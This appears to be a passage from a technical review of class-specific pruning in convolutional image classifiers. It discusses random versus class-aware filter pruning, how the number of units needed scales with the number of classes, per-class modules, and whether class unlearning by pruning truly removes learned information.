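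Choosing filters by class may be unnecessary if the network is fine-tuned afterwards. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) pruned ImageNet networks for 52 classes that correspond to the 20 PASCAL objects. Removing random filters worked about as well as the other strategies. With 25% pruning, accuracy came close to the 87% of a network trained only on those 52 classes. So good accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a class-aware method found the units those classes relied on before pruning.

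### How size grows with the number of classes

If every class had its own units, a network's size would grow in proportion to the number of classes kept, but it grows more slowly when classes share units. The table compares, for example, the 20-unit sets in VGG-16's 512-unit layer when they have no units in common and when they overlap at random.

| Classes kept | Units needed without sharing | Units needed with random overlap |
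|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 92 |
| 10 | 200 | 168 |
| 25 | 500 | 323 |
| 50 | more than the layer has | 442 |
| 100 | more than the layer has | 502 |

Related classes, such as ski resorts and snowfields, probably share more units than they would by chance, which would slow the growth further. But the combined set may be too small to tell the classes apart, because each set of 20 units was only tested on separating one class from the rest.

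If the units that different classes use overlap at random, the first few classes need most of the units and later ones add few. Going from 1,000 classes to 50 would then save few units, while going down to five would save many. The experiments with chosen classes don't contradict this, but each used only one number of classes. The 744 neurons left for RIVAL10 could be ten separate groups of about 74 or one group that all ten classes share. To tell which, researchers would have to prune the same network for one class, then two, then five, and count the units each time.

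### One module per class

Another way to use class-specific units is to split a network into one module per class and run only the modules a device needs. Formica and colleagues point out that the certified channel sets of Anani and colleagues come close to such modules, and contrast them with their own single network for all classes. An average set contains 34% of the channels in ResNet-101. If every layer kept that share, one module would need about 0.34², or 12%, of the full network's arithmetic, because the amount of arithmetic in a layer depends on both its input and its output channels. Running nine modules separately would then take about as much arithmetic as running the whole network once.

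Modules also have to work together, and the scores of Anani and colleagues don't include false alarms. If the ship module and the truck module both accept a picture of a truck, their outputs must be comparable for the picture to be classified correctly, and the way the channels are selected doesn't ensure that.

### Deleting a class

An engineer may also want a network to stop recognising a class, for example because people have withdrawn their photographs from the training data. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) finds each filter's highest activation on every image, averages these values over the unwanted class and over all other classes, and prunes the filters with the largest difference between the two averages. How strongly a filter responds to a class is an imperfect guide to its effect on the network's recognition of that class.

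Deleting one class can have little effect on overall accuracy. In Bau and colleagues' ski resort ablation, removing 20 units lowered it by 0.7 points. Deleting several classes does more damage because classes share units. If each class's top 20 units overlapped with the others' at random, deleting ten classes would remove about 168 of the 512 units, including about a third of the top 20 for each remaining class.

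A pruned network that no longer outputs a class's label may still contain information about that class. Iofinova describes a strict definition of unlearning, under which the weights must become what they would have been without the deleted data. Removing a few units doesn't achieve that, because the remaining weights still reflect training on the deleted images. She notes that a little fine-tuning, or even quantisation, can bring back supposedly deleted knowledge in language models. Image classifiers may have the same weakness, since Nanda and colleagues could classify pictures well from a random fifth of a layer. To check whether the information is gone, an engineer can train a new output layer on the remaining units and see whether it recognises the class.
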